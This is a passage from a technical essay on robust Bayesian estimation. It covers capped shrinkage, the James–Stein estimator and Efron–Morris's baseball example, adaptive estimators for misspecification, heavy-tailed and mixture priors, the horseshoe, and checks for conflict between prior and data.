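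Roberto Clemente started the season at .400. The uncapped estimate was .290 and the capped one .351, and he went on to hit .346. Thurman Munson started at .178. The uncapped estimate was .244 and the capped one .218, but he hit .316 for the rest of the season, so the cap increased what was already the largest error in the set. Clemente was an exceptional hitter and Munson had merely begun badly, but the cap applied to both because their early results were far from the average. Over all 18 players, the total squared error of the raw averages was 3.5 times that of the uncapped estimates, 3.0 times that of the estimates with this cap and 3.9 times that of the estimates with a looser one. Eighteen players in one season are too few to show which cap is best, but they show that a cap can reduce the total error.

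A cap makes estimates much less accurate when a strong prior is justified. In the survey about attractive parents and their daughters, a cap of one standard error would have left the estimate at 4.7 percentage points instead of 0.2, which is larger than the shift Gelman cites for a famine. If the sceptical prior is right, the cap raises the typical error from about 0.5 points to about 1.3. A cap is more useful the more doubt there is about the prior, and there is very little doubt about the human sex ratio.

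### How much doubt a cap expresses

Koenker and Gu make that proportion explicit by showing that the limited translation rule solves a slightly loosened version of the ε-contamination problem, in which the opponent may choose any distribution for the contaminated measurements, not just for the true values behind them. Each cap therefore corresponds to a probability that the prior is wrong. In the running example, M = 1 suits an analyst who thinks there is roughly an 11% chance that the prior is wrong in the most damaging way.

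They also solve the original problem numerically, using optimisation software that did not exist when Berger called it messy. The exact rule is smoother than the limited translation rule near the prior mean and oscillates around the limited translation rule further out. In simulations with a normal prior of standard deviation 1, the two were almost indistinguishable. The full prior had an average squared error of 0.50, compared with 1.00 for the raw measurements. Allowing for 5% contamination raised the error to 0.53, 10% to 0.55, 20% to 0.60 and 40% to 0.69. By the bound above, the caps limit the worst-case risk to about 2.0 for 5% contamination and 1.65 for 10%.

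The exact rule is worth the extra effort when the prior is less regular. When half the true values were −2 and half were 2, allowing for 20% contamination raised the average error from 0.27 to 0.41 with the exact rule and to 0.48 with the simpler one.

All these guarantees treat estimates close to the measurement as safe, which depends on the noise being normal. If errors are occasionally very large, an extreme measurement is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery, and the best response is to shrink it more. A limited translation rule shrinks it proportionally less. In another simulation by Koenker and Gu, one in five errors came from a distribution three times as wide as that of the rest. A procedure that assumed normal noise had an average squared error of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for one that allowed for outliers. When the noise was normal, the first procedure's error was 0.44 and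 the second's was 0.61. Protecting against outliers therefore conflicts with protecting against a wrong prior, because the first requires shrinking extreme measurements more and the second requires shrinking them less.

### When nobody knows how biased an assumption is

Economists face the same problem but don't describe it in terms of priors. They often have two estimates of the same quantity, one unbiased but noisy and the other precise but dependent on an extra assumption, so it may be biased by an unknown amount. Using only the precise estimate amounts to an extremely strong prior that its bias is zero.

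Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2024), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, compare estimators with an oracle who knows an upper bound B on the size of the bias and uses the minimax rule for biases up to B. The oracle uses the precise estimate if B = 0 and the noisy one if there is no bound. Because an ordinary analyst does not know B, Armstrong, Kline and Sun consider every value of B and calculate the percentage by which an estimator's worst-case risk over biases up to B exceeds the oracle's. The highest of these percentages is the estimator's worst-case adaptation regret, and the optimally adaptive estimator minimizes it. They find that estimator by solving a minimax problem in which the loss at each bias is divided by the oracle's risk there, so that errors count more where the oracle's risk is low.

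One of their examples is Gentzkow and colleagues' study of how newspapers affected turnout in American presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. The original regression implied that one more newspaper in a county raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille later showed that 46% of the weights this regression gives to the effects in different counties and years are negative, so its estimate can be biased if those effects differ. Their estimator avoids negative weights and gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14.

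The optimally adaptive estimate is 0.36. A simpler version, which can be worked out by hand, gives the same answer. It starts from 0.43 and moves towards the precise estimate by at most 0.64 standard errors of the difference between the two. That standard error is about 0.107, so the estimate moves by 0.07, to 0.36. This is limited translation again, with a prior that puts all its probability on zero bias and a cap chosen to keep the regret low.

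| Estimator | Estimate | Worst-case risk, compared with the noisy estimator | Largest excess over the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy but unbiased | 0.43 | the same | 145% |
| Precise but possibly biased | 0.26 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Optimally adaptive | 0.36 | 39% higher | 44% |
| Simple capped version | 0.36 | 25% higher | 46% |

If the precise estimator is unbiased, both adaptive versions have a risk about 40% below the noisy estimator's. Many researchers would instead test whether the two estimates differ significantly and keep the precise one if they don't. Here the difference falls just short of significance, so they would ignore the 0.43 entirely. At moderate biases, the risk of this practice can be more than twice the oracle's.

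Adapting improves the estimate but cannot make its confidence interval much shorter. According to Armstrong and colleagues, an interval that is valid for every possible bias must on average be nearly as long as the ordinary one around the noisy estimate. An interval of that ordinary length around the simple capped estimate has coverage between 93% and 98%, depending on the bias. Even 93% is far better than the near-zero coverage of an uncapped strong prior, but the interval is no shorter than the ordinary one, although the capped estimate is more precise.

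### Someone still has to choose the cap

One objection is that the analyst still has to choose the cap by judgement, whether it is Hodges and Lehmann's ceiling, the distance M or the share ε. Someone who cannot defend a prior may find it no easier to defend a cap. Koenker and Gu admit that choosing such settings "remains a delicate issue".

A cap is easier to choose than a prior because it specifies how much loss the analyst will accept, whereas a prior is a claim about the world that can be badly wrong without the analyst noticing. If the noise is normal, the bound σ² + M² on the risk holds whatever the true value is. The average gain is also not very sensitive to the exact cap. In the running example, any cap between 1 and 2 keeps at least 88% of that gain, though the worst-case risk ranges from 2 to 5.

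Armstrong and colleagues offer another reply, building on Leonard Savage's argument that minimax decisions can help people with different priors to agree. They imagine several committees, each believing in a different bound on the bias and preferring the minimax rule for that bound. The committees can all adopt a single estimator without agreeing on the bound, but only if its regret is small, meaning that it does nearly as well as each committee's preferred rule.

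Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, run into this limit when they extend the approach to doubts about the likelihood. They judge an estimator by its worst expected loss over possible distributions of the data, minus a penalty that grows with a distribution's distance from the analyst's model. The analyst has to set the size of the penalty, and a small penalty expresses strong distrust of the model. With squared error and no restrictions on how the model might fail, the maximum likelihood estimate remains optimal in large samples, whatever the penalty. But if the analyst trusts some features of the model more than others, the best estimate depends on the penalty. In the main case they compute, an estimator that adapts to every penalty has a risk up to about 50% above the best for each. They write that whether this is acceptable "seems to depend on one's priorities".

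Worst-case risk can rise by far more than 50%. Armstrong and colleagues also re-analysed a well-known study of how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. A simple comparison of people with more and less schooling gives a very precise estimate of 7.1%, but it may be biased because able people may both stay in school longer and earn more. An estimate based on people's quarter of birth avoids that bias and gives 10.2%, but its standard error is dozens of times as large. The optimally adaptive estimate is 7.1%, the same as the simple comparison, because ignoring such a precise figure would sacrifice a great deal of accuracy if it were unbiased. But the adaptive estimator's worst-case risk is more than five times that of the unbiased one, and Armstrong and colleagues doubt that a sceptic would accept it. They therefore cap the worst-case risk at 50% above the unbiased estimator's, which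 raises the estimate to 8.0%, or 8.5% with the simpler version. When an assumption offers this much extra precision, believers and sceptics disagree most about what they would accept, so the analyst's choice of ceiling largely decides the answer.

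## Estimating the prior from many related cases

An analyst with a single quantity to estimate has to guess how widely true values of its kind are spread. With many similar quantities, the data themselves provide evidence about that spread. Noise makes the raw estimates differ more than the true values do, and if the noise is independent of the true values, the variances add:

variance of the raw estimates = τ² + σ²

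Subtracting the noise variance σ² from the variance of the raw estimates leaves an estimate of τ², the variance of the true values. The analyst can then centre a prior on the average of the raw estimates and give it the estimated variance. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. A hierarchical model instead puts priors on the prior's centre and spread, so that the posterior also reflects uncertainty about them.

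The standard example is Efron and Morris's data on 18 baseball players. A batting average is hits divided by times at bat, and a thousandth of it is called a point. After 45 times at bat each, the players' averages had a standard deviation of 70 points around a mean of .265. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce about 66 points. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 23 points for real differences in ability. Efron and Morris's formula, which corrects for the small number of players, gives 34. As a check, the players' averages over the rest of the season give about 27 points after chance variation is removed.

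### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose there are k measurements X₁, …, Xₖ, each with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and the analyst picks a value m to shrink them towards. The estimator that James and Stein published in 1961 is

m + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − m), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − m)²

This has the same form as the posterior mean under a normal prior, with (k − 2)/S in place of the prior's weight, 1/(1 + τ²). If the true values come from a normal distribution centred on m, (k − 2)/S equals 1/(1 + τ²) on average. When S is less than k − 2, the estimator overshoots m, and stopping at m lowers the risk further.

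The famous theorem about this estimator needs no prior at all. For three or more means, its total squared error is lower on average than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The proof starts from the same expansion as the bound for a capped estimate. Write each estimate as Xᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −(k − 2)(Xᵢ − m)/S is the correction. The total risk is then

k + E[Σgᵢ²] + 2E[Σ(Xᵢ − θᵢ)gᵢ]

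The sum of the gᵢ² is (k − 2)²/S. For normal noise, integration by parts shows that E[(Xᵢ − θᵢ)gᵢ] equals the expected slope of gᵢ as Xᵢ changes, and these slopes add up to −(k − 2)²/S. Putting the pieces together gives

total risk = k − (k − 2)² E[1/S]

The raw measurements have a total risk of k, and the subtracted term is positive for any set of true values. If every true value equals m, the shrinkage estimator's total risk is 2, however many means there are. As the true values move away from m, S grows and the estimator's advantage falls towards zero. With only one or two means, no estimator has a lower total risk than the raw measurements for every set of true values. An analyst who shrinks towards the average of the measurements, as Efron and Morris did, replaces k − 2 with k − 3 and needs at least four means.

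Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, give a more intuitive explanation, which they credit to the statistician Stephen Stigler. On a graph with measurements on the horizontal axis and true values on the vertical axis, using each raw measurement as the estimate gives a 45-degree line. That line is right for predicting a measurement from a true value. But the analyst has to predict true values from measurements, and the best line for that is flatter, because the highest measurements are usually high partly by luck.

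The formula assumes that all measurements are equally noisy, which is rare in practice. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador, using samples of very different sizes. The city with the highest raw rate, 29% above expectation, had a standard error of 30 percentage points. Their method, which shrinks noisier estimates more, cut its figure to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The city in second place, at 21% with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19% and became first.

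### Why the guarantee covers only the total

Suppose 99 of 100 true values equal m and the last one is ten standard errors away. S then averages about 200, so the estimator moves every measurement roughly halfway towards m. This lowers the risk for each of the 99 from 1 to about 0.25. The estimate for the outlier misses by about five standard errors, so its risk is about 25. The total risk falls from 100 to about 51, but half of that comes from the outlier. According to Efron and Morris, the risk for a single member can be as much as k/4 times that of its raw measurement, so the maximum risk for an individual increases with the size of the group.

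The theorem's guarantee therefore holds for someone who cares equally about every error. Morris (1983) points out in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* that it fails if errors about one member count even twice as much as the average. For example, a team negotiating Roberto Clemente's contract gains nothing from better estimates of the other 17 players.

The quantities don't have to be related for shrinkage to lower the total risk. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example in which the analyst adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, the estimator pulls that figure towards 27%, the average of all 19 numbers. If the analyst records the same sample as 60% domestic, the estimator pulls that figure down as well, and the two estimates no longer add up to 100%. Both sets of estimates have a lower total risk than the raw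 figures. The theorem therefore gives no reason to believe that shrinkage has improved any particular estimate. To believe that, the analyst needs a further assumption about how the cases are related.

### Clemente and the other seventeen

Efron and Morris wanted one unusually good hitter in their data, to test the method under difficult conditions. They chose Clemente, who had batted 45 times by 26 April 1970, and added every other player whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 times at bat that week or the next. On a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, their uncapped estimates had a total squared error of 5.01, compared with 17.56 for the raw averages. The estimates were closer for 15 of the 18 players, all except Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez.

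Most of that gain came from giving little weight to each player's early results. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, calculate that predicting .265 for every player would have reduced the mean squared error by 68% relative to the raw averages. Efron and Morris's method reduced it by 71%.

Limited translation raised Clemente's estimate from .290 to near his final .346, but it needs a cap. Pericchi and Perez replace the normal prior with a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make exceptional players less surprising. With the prior's centre and quartiles unchanged, Clemente's estimate rises to .314 and the mean squared error over all 18 players falls by 5%. Of the seven models they fitted, only the three based on Cauchy priors have 80% prediction intervals that contain .346.

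This is modest evidence for heavy tails. Clemente was already known to be the player for whom the normal prior had failed. The model with the lowest error estimates his average at .291, almost the same as the original estimate, and its interval covers his final average only because it extends further up. Thurman Munson's estimate was already far too low, and the Cauchy prior makes it slightly worse, lowering it from .245 to .238. Two standard scores for comparing models also slightly favour normal priors. Pericchi and Perez trust the intervals and errors more, but 18 players are too few to settle how heavy the tails should be. They also find that the choice between empirical Bayes and a full hierarchical model matters much less than the choice of tails.

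### Exchangeability

Exchangeability is the assumption that justifies pooling. Cases are exchangeable if swapping their labels would not change the analyst's probabilities, because nothing known in advance sets any case apart. For someone who has never heard of baseball, the 18 players are exchangeable. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was an exceptional hitter, so for them he was not exchangeable with the rest, and a prior built from the group left out that knowledge.

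Morris warns that adding a pitcher's batting average, or the success rate of a new product, to the 18 players would probably make the estimates worse for both groups. Suppose 36 of the first 45 customers like the product. This one case makes the true values look far more spread out than they are among hitters, so the method moves each player's estimate only 22% of the way to the average instead of 79%. The players' total squared error rises from 5.0 to 11.8, which undoes more than half of the improvement. The product's estimate also gets worse, dropping from 80% to about 70%, because the method pulls it toward the players' low batting averages.

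Analysts can often restore exchangeability by accounting for known differences. Morris describes how Fay and Herriot estimated incomes in American areas with fewer than 500 people, where the census sample was too small to be reliable. They shrank each area's figure towards the income predicted from its housing values and tax returns. This required only the deviations from those predictions to be exchangeable, not the areas themselves.

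### Intervals that are right on average

Morris also calculated 95% intervals for the 18 players, widening them to allow for uncertainty about the estimated prior. They are still 37% shorter than the usual intervals, and they contain all 18 later averages. Munson's interval runs from .152 to .320 and just includes his later average, which the usual interval misses because it stops at .304.

As with any prior that fits, such intervals achieve their stated coverage only on average across groups. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, explains that coverage for any one group can be close to zero. When the noise and the true values have the same spread, a 95% interval covers the truth 99% of the time for a group at the centre, but 78% of the time at two standard deviations from the centre and 41% at three. The average is still 95% because few groups lie that far out.

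In the example with 99 equal values and one outlier, the average coverage is about 98%, but the outlier's interval almost never contains its true value. Outliers are often the cases that matter most. Hoff mentions students with low test-taking ability and counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. A health department looking for dangerous counties would get the least reliable intervals for those counties.

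### Priors from collections of past studies

The cases can also be whole studies. Van Zwet and Gelman used this approach to correct exaggerated effects, which are common because researchers tend to notice and publish estimates that chance has made large. They divided each study's estimate by its standard error, which gives every study a noise variance of 1, and fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the results. For the 86 psychology replications, the mixture has standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.1. Subtracting 1 from each variance gives standard deviations of 0.7 and 4.0 for the true effects, measured in standard errors.

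Suppose a psychology study estimates an effect of 0.3 (on the log odds scale) with a standard error of 0.2. The prior from the replications halves the estimate to 0.15, and the 95% interval, originally −0.1 to 0.7, becomes −0.12 to 0.55. With the prior from the 178 late-stage drug trials, the same estimate would fall only to about 0.24, because true effects in those trials tend to be larger relative to the noise.

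The project that replicated the psychology studies found effects half as large, on average, as those in the original papers. Van Zwet and Gelman's prior, built from the replications alone, typically shrinks estimates by a factor of 1.5 to 2. This suggests that the amount of shrinkage is about right, although the comparison is loose because publication had already filtered the original results.

Publication bias can also distort the prior. A collection of published successes would make large effects look typical and lead to too little shrinkage, so van Zwet and Gelman chose replications and late-stage trials, whose results are nearly always reported. Even with an unbiased collection, the researcher has to accept the new study as exchangeable with the old ones. Researchers often object that their study is unique, but van Zwet and Gelman reply that just knowing the field provides a lot of information,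 and that anyone with more specific knowledge can use a narrower collection.

Because their prior is in units of the standard error, it gets narrower as the study grows. Analysing 100 participants and then updating with 300 more therefore gives a different answer from analysing all 400 at once, which breaks the rules of Bayesian updating. They accept this to get a default that anyone can apply to a published estimate and its standard error.

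### Priors from past A/B tests

Online companies run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. A company that has run hundreds of these tests can build a prior from them. Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, examined such priors in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (August 2026). The prior they study combines a probability that a change has no effect with a normal distribution for the effects of changes that do have one.

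In their simulations, 30% of changes had a real effect. The table compares the correct prior with two estimated from unrepresentative collections. The last column is the chance of declaring at least one effect in a test with ten metrics when none of them has changed.

| Source of the prior | Mean squared error (thousandths) | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prior | 2.7 | 7% |
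| Successful past tests only | 4.5 | about 20% |
| Two different programmes pooled | 10.4 | about 10% |

If the company keeps only its successful tests, the estimated share of changes with no effect drops to almost nothing, and the prior then gives almost no protection against false positives. Pooling with a programme that has a different distribution of effects made the prior nearly twice as wide as it should have been, so it shrank the estimates too little. The pooled prior did worse than a conventional method that uses no prior, checks the results on 14 planned occasions and reports the raw difference. That method had an error of 5.9, though part of the gap arises because it also stops tests by a different rule. Mixing metrics that are easy to move with metrics that are hard to move causes a similar problem, because the prior shrinks estimates for the first kind too much and for the second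 too little. Collecting more data of the same kind solves none of these problems.

A small collection is a separate problem, which adding more cases solves. Schultzberg and Frånberg find that the estimated prior stabilizes after about 200 past experiments. Recording many metrics in each experiment doesn't make up for having few experiments, since metrics from the same test are correlated. With only ten past experiments, the estimated prior sometimes raised the evidence required so much that a test needed about 1,260 users per version, compared with about 195 under the correct prior. They advise companies with too few past experiments not to use an estimated prior.

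Those companies may not lose much accuracy. In the same simulations, a plain normal prior scaled to the size of effect the test was designed to detect had an error of 3.0, compared with 2.7 for the correct prior. But that scale happened to match the simulated effects, which real companies can't count on. Even a large and complete collection can go out of date, because new changes tend to have smaller effects once a company has made the easy improvements. A prior based on the company's history will then shrink the new results too little.

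## Priors that give way when the data disagree

A normal prior shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, however badly the prior fits the data, unless the analyst adds a cap. A prior with a different shape can limit the resulting error through Bayes' theorem alone. Whether it does depends on its tails, meaning how quickly its density falls far from the centre.

When a measurement lands far from the prior's centre, either the true value is unusual or the noise was unusually large. Which explanation is more likely depends on the tails of the prior and of the noise distribution. If the prior has heavier tails, an unusual true value becomes by far the more likely explanation as the gap grows, and the estimate moves towards the measurement.

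### How the tails set the pull

Let m(x) be the likelihood of a measurement x averaged over the prior. With normal noise,

posterior mean = x + σ² × (slope of log m(x))

This follows from the normal likelihood, whose derivative with respect to x is (θ − x)/σ² times the likelihood itself. Averaging that derivative over the prior and dividing by m(x) gives (posterior mean − x)/σ². The second term of the formula is therefore the amount by which the prior shifts the estimate away from x.

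For a normal prior centred on zero, the pull is σ²x/(τ² + σ²), which grows in proportion to x. For a Cauchy prior, m(x) falls like 1/x² when x is large, so the pull is about 2σ²/x and fades as x grows. For a Student-t prior with ν degrees of freedom, it is about (ν + 1)σ²/x. In the running example, with σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the normal prior pulls a measurement of 3 down by 2.4 and a measurement of 10 down by 8. A Cauchy prior with the same quartiles pulls them down by 1.15 and 0.2, and its pull never exceeds about 1.3. This weaker pull is how the Cauchy prior raised Clemente's estimate.

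In *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009) call the usual normal and beta priors "dogmatic" because their influence has no limit. In one of their examples, experience with similar drugs suggests that about 20% of patients will respond, which the analyst expresses as a beta prior with the weight of data from 15 patients. Then 16 of 20 patients respond. The beta prior gives an estimate of 54%, and a Cauchy prior with a matching centre and scale (on the log-odds scale) gives 77%.

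Two trials of a rotavirus vaccine provide a real example. In a Finnish trial, 8 of 1,128 vaccinated children had an episode of gastroenteritis, compared with 92 of 1,145 on placebo. In a later trial in Venezuela, the counts were 70 of 1,112 and 135 of 1,095. The Venezuelan data alone suggest that the vaccine cut the odds of an episode by 52%. A normal prior based on the Finnish trial carries only about a sixth as much information as the Venezuelan data, yet it raises the estimate to 63%. With a Cauchy prior, the estimate is 53%. The researchers who ran the trial concluded that children in the two countries responded differently because their exposure to the virus differed.

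A referee objected that someone who had built a prior carefully would want it to influence the result, or at least want any conflict with the data investigated. In reply, Fúquene and colleagues recommend choosing the prior's tails for robustness, because people may know its centre and scale but hardly ever its tails. Nobody can say, for example, whether their belief follows a normal distribution or a Student-t with six degrees of freedom.

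That reply is convincing for most priors, but analysts sometimes do know about the tails, as with the human sex ratio. In the survey of attractive parents, a Cauchy prior with the same quartiles as the sceptical normal prior would have given an estimate of about 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.2. An estimate of 1.8 points is more than three times the largest ordinary difference on record. Cook, a co-author of the paper, writes on his blog that when a prior rests on well-understood physical principles, it may make sense to give the noise the heavier tails. The model then discounts an extreme measurement as an outlier and keeps the prior.

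O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that heavy-tailed models eventually reject a conflicting source of information. The proofs cover models with one or many location parameters, but not models as complex as those in routine use. Gagnon (2021) studies heavy-tailed models in regression.

### A prior with a fallback

A more explicit way to express doubt is to mix the informative prior with a much wider one, as a fallback in case the first is wrong. In drug trials, for instance, the informative prior can come from an earlier study.

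Suppose the analyst gives a weight of 0.9 to N(0, 0.5²), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and 0.1 to N(0, 10²). The posterior is also a mixture, but with updated weights. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, give the formula for the informative part's new weight:

w′ = w m₁(x) / (w m₁(x) + (1 − w) m₂(x))

Here w is the starting weight of the informative part, and m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the densities that the informative part and the fallback give to the measurement. At x = 3, these densities are 0.0097 and 0.038. The fallback's density is about four times as high, but it started with only a ninth as much weight as the informative part, so the informative part keeps about 70% of the weight. The estimate is the weighted average of 0.6 from the informative part and 2.97 from the fallback, or about 1.3. At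 x = 5, the informative part keeps less than 1% of the weight and the estimate is about 4.9.

The next table compares the estimates from four priors. The last column widens the fallback to N(0, 100²).

| Measurement | Normal prior | Cauchy prior | Mixture, fallback N(0, 10²) | Mixture, fallback N(0, 100²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.85 | 1.32 | 0.70 |
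| 4 | 0.80 | 3.30 | 3.56 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 4.53 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 9.79 | 9.90 | 10.00 |

If the informative part of the mixture is right, the mixture's average risk is about 0.22, only slightly above the 0.20 for the normal prior and below the 0.29 for the normal prior with a cap of M = 1. The mixture does poorly when the data conflict moderately with the informative part, as the risks at single true values show.

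| Distance from the prior's centre to the truth | Risk, normal prior | Risk, normal prior with cap | Risk, mixture with fallback N(0, 10²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 64 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With the cap, the risk approaches 2 and stays there. With the mixture, it climbs to about 3.4 and then falls back to 1, the risk of using the raw measurement alone. An analyst who expects the prior to be either about right or completely wrong will prefer the mixture. The cap is safer if the prior might be off by two or three standard errors.

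The mixture's posterior also shows the conflict more clearly. At x = 3, the normal prior's posterior standard deviation is still 0.45, but the mixture's is about 1.3, larger than that of the noise. The mixture's posterior has one peak near 0.6 and a lower one near 3, so the estimate of 1.3 is a compromise between two explanations of the data. Weru and colleagues treat strong double peaks like these as a sign of unresolved conflict. An analyst who sees them should probably report both peaks, because the average describes neither.

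### Why a vaguer fallback protects less

A wider fallback can give less protection when the informative part is wrong. With N(0, 100²) as the fallback, the informative part keeps about 96% of the weight at x = 3, and the estimate drops from 1.3 to 0.7. The fallback now spreads the same probability over ten times the range, so its density at x = 3 falls from 0.038 to 0.004. That is lower than the informative part's 0.0097, even though the measurement is far out in that part's tail.

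Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. A wide enough fallback leaves most of the weight on the informative part, whatever the measurement. At x = 5, a fallback with a standard deviation of about 2,700 would leave the two parts with equal weight.

A common remedy is a unit-information prior, which carries as much information as one observation. If x is the average of 100 patients and its standard error is 1, this prior has a standard deviation of 10, as in the first mixture. If x is a single observation with the same standard error, the prior's standard deviation is only 1, and the fallback itself pulls the estimate halfway to the centre. Weru and colleagues also consider a Student-t fallback with three degrees of freedom, whose heavy tails ensure that the analysis drops the informative part when the data severely conflict with it.

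*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that a suitable starting weight can also make an extremely wide fallback produce the same posterior weights as a moderate one. In the example, the N(0, 100²) fallback behaves almost like the N(0, 10²) one if the informative part starts with 47% of the weight instead of 90%. But then the 47% no longer measures how much the analyst trusts the informative prior, because it also depends on how wide the fallback is.

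### The horseshoe

When an analyst estimates hundreds of quantities and expects most of them to be practically zero, one normal prior for all of them works badly. If it is narrow enough to suppress the noise, it flattens the few large effects as well. One answer is a mixture for each quantity, with a spike of probability exactly at zero and a wide distribution for the rest. Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2010), in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals*, proposed a smooth alternative:

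θᵢ ~ N(0, λᵢ²τ²), where λᵢ follows a half-Cauchy distribution

The shared scale τ sets how strongly the prior shrinks all the quantities, and a large λᵢ reduces the shrinkage of quantity i. If τ and the noise standard deviation both equal 1, the prior removes a share κᵢ = 1/(1 + λᵢ²) of measurement i. Each λᵢ has a half-Cauchy distribution (the positive half of a Cauchy), which gives κᵢ a U-shaped distribution that looks like a horseshoe. Most of the probability is near zero (no shrinkage) or near one (total shrinkage), and only a third lies between ¼ and ¾.

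The resulting prior for θᵢ has infinite density at zero and tails that fall off as 1/θ², like those of a Cauchy distribution. It therefore pulls the estimates for small measurements almost to zero and leaves those for very large measurements nearly unchanged. Carvalho and colleagues prove that, for any fixed τ, the gap between the measurement and the estimate is bounded. The risk is therefore bounded too, whatever the true value of θᵢ.

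The horseshoe's main rival is the lasso, which corresponds to a double-exponential prior. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) points out that the lasso shrinks even large measurements by an amount that does not vanish. With noise of 1, Carvalho and colleagues put the double-exponential prior's pull on a large measurement at √2/τ. This pull stays constant as the measurement grows, but the small τ needed to suppress noise near zero makes it large. The horseshoe avoids this compromise, and *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) describes it as a standard benchmark for problems with few real effects.

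Carvalho and colleagues estimate τ from all the measurements together, so the data determine how rare large effects are. The horseshoe is still a bet that effects are either negligible or large. If all the true effects were moderate, a normal prior with a well-estimated spread would have lower average risk.

### A limit on the average damage

All these remedies change the prior's shape to limit the risk at a single true value. An analyst may care more about the average risk over many true values, where a wrong shape does less harm. Chen (2024), in *On the Robustness of Posterior Means*, considers an analyst who uses a prior G₁ when the true values come from G₀. Both distributions can have any shape, as long as they have mean zero and a variance of at most V.

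Chen first proves that the analyst's estimates have a mean square of at most 6V + 4σ². The average squared error is at most twice the sum of the mean squares of the estimates and the true values, so the average risk is at most 14V + 8σ². In the earlier example, where the true values had a standard deviation of 2 and the analyst assumed 0.5, this bound is 64, while the actual average risk was 2.6. The bound guarantees that average risk stays finite, but it is too loose to help an analyst choose between priors.

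The ceiling also rises with the noise, which seems unnecessary, since an analyst who ignored the data and always answered zero would have an average risk of at most V. Chen removes this dependence by adding a condition on the tails of the analyst's prior. The probability of values beyond s, in either direction, must fall at least as fast as C/sᵏ for some constant C and some k greater than 2. The ceiling then depends only on V, C and k.

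A Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom meets the condition. The Cauchy and the horseshoe do not, and their variance is infinite, so neither of Chen's results covers them. The restriction makes practical sense because very noisy data will include some measurements that are extreme by chance. Under a prior with very heavy tails, the estimates stay close to the most extreme of these measurements, and the resulting errors grow with the noise. Heavy tails therefore protect against a wrong prior but leave the estimates more exposed to bad data.

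An earlier version of the note claimed that a ceiling independent of the noise exists without any tail condition. Chen withdrew that claim because the proof treated the posterior weights of a mixture as fixed, when they depend on the data. The shift from 70% to under 1% between x = 3 and x = 5 shows how strong that dependence can be.

### Detecting a conflict

Analysts can also keep an ordinary prior and check whether the data conflict with it. The statistician George Box proposed the standard check in 1980. The prior and the noise together imply a distribution for the measurement, called the prior predictive distribution. The analyst calculates how often that distribution would produce a measurement at least as extreme as the observed one, which is the p-value. In the running example, the predictive variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so x = 3 is 2.68 standard deviations from the centre and the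 p-value is about 0.007. For the vaccine trials, the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

The check often misses damaging conflicts when the data are weak. If the truth is 2 away from the prior's centre, the prior raises the risk from 1 to 2.6, but the p-value falls below 0.05 only about 42% of the time. At a distance of 3, the p-value falls below 0.05 about 79% of the time. The check also cannot detect a prior that is too wide, so passing it is no evidence that a wide prior is a good one. At x = 3, a prior of N(0, 10²) has a p-value of about 0.77, and an even wider prior would have a higher one.

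*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents software that calculates Box's p-value and four other measures of conflict. One, the S-value, is the p-value converted into bits of surprise, about 7 for x = 3. Another is the distance between the data and the prior's centre in prior standard deviations, which is 6 here. Penn stresses that all five depend on this same distance, so they are "not five independent pieces of evidence".

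In Penn's example, a made-up cancer trial, two experts' combined prior puts the response rate at about 36%, and 18 of 40 patients (45%) respond. The p-value for conflict between this prior and the data is 0.50. A deliberately sceptical prior centred on 20% gives a p-value of 0.026, which the software labels a mild conflict. By default, the software uses a threshold of 0.05 and a normal approximation. Its general false-alarm rate is still an open question, which Penn leaves to a later paper.

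Box's check needs a single summary of the data to compare with the prior, but complicated models may have dozens of parameters and no obvious summary for each. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) instead strengthen or weaken the prior slightly and see whether the posterior moves. They do this by raising the prior density to a power α. For a normal prior, α = 2 halves the variance and α = ½ doubles it. They do the same to the likelihood, which is like having more or less data. Their software, priorsense, reweights the simulated draws the analyst already has, so the analyst usually doesn't need to refit the model.

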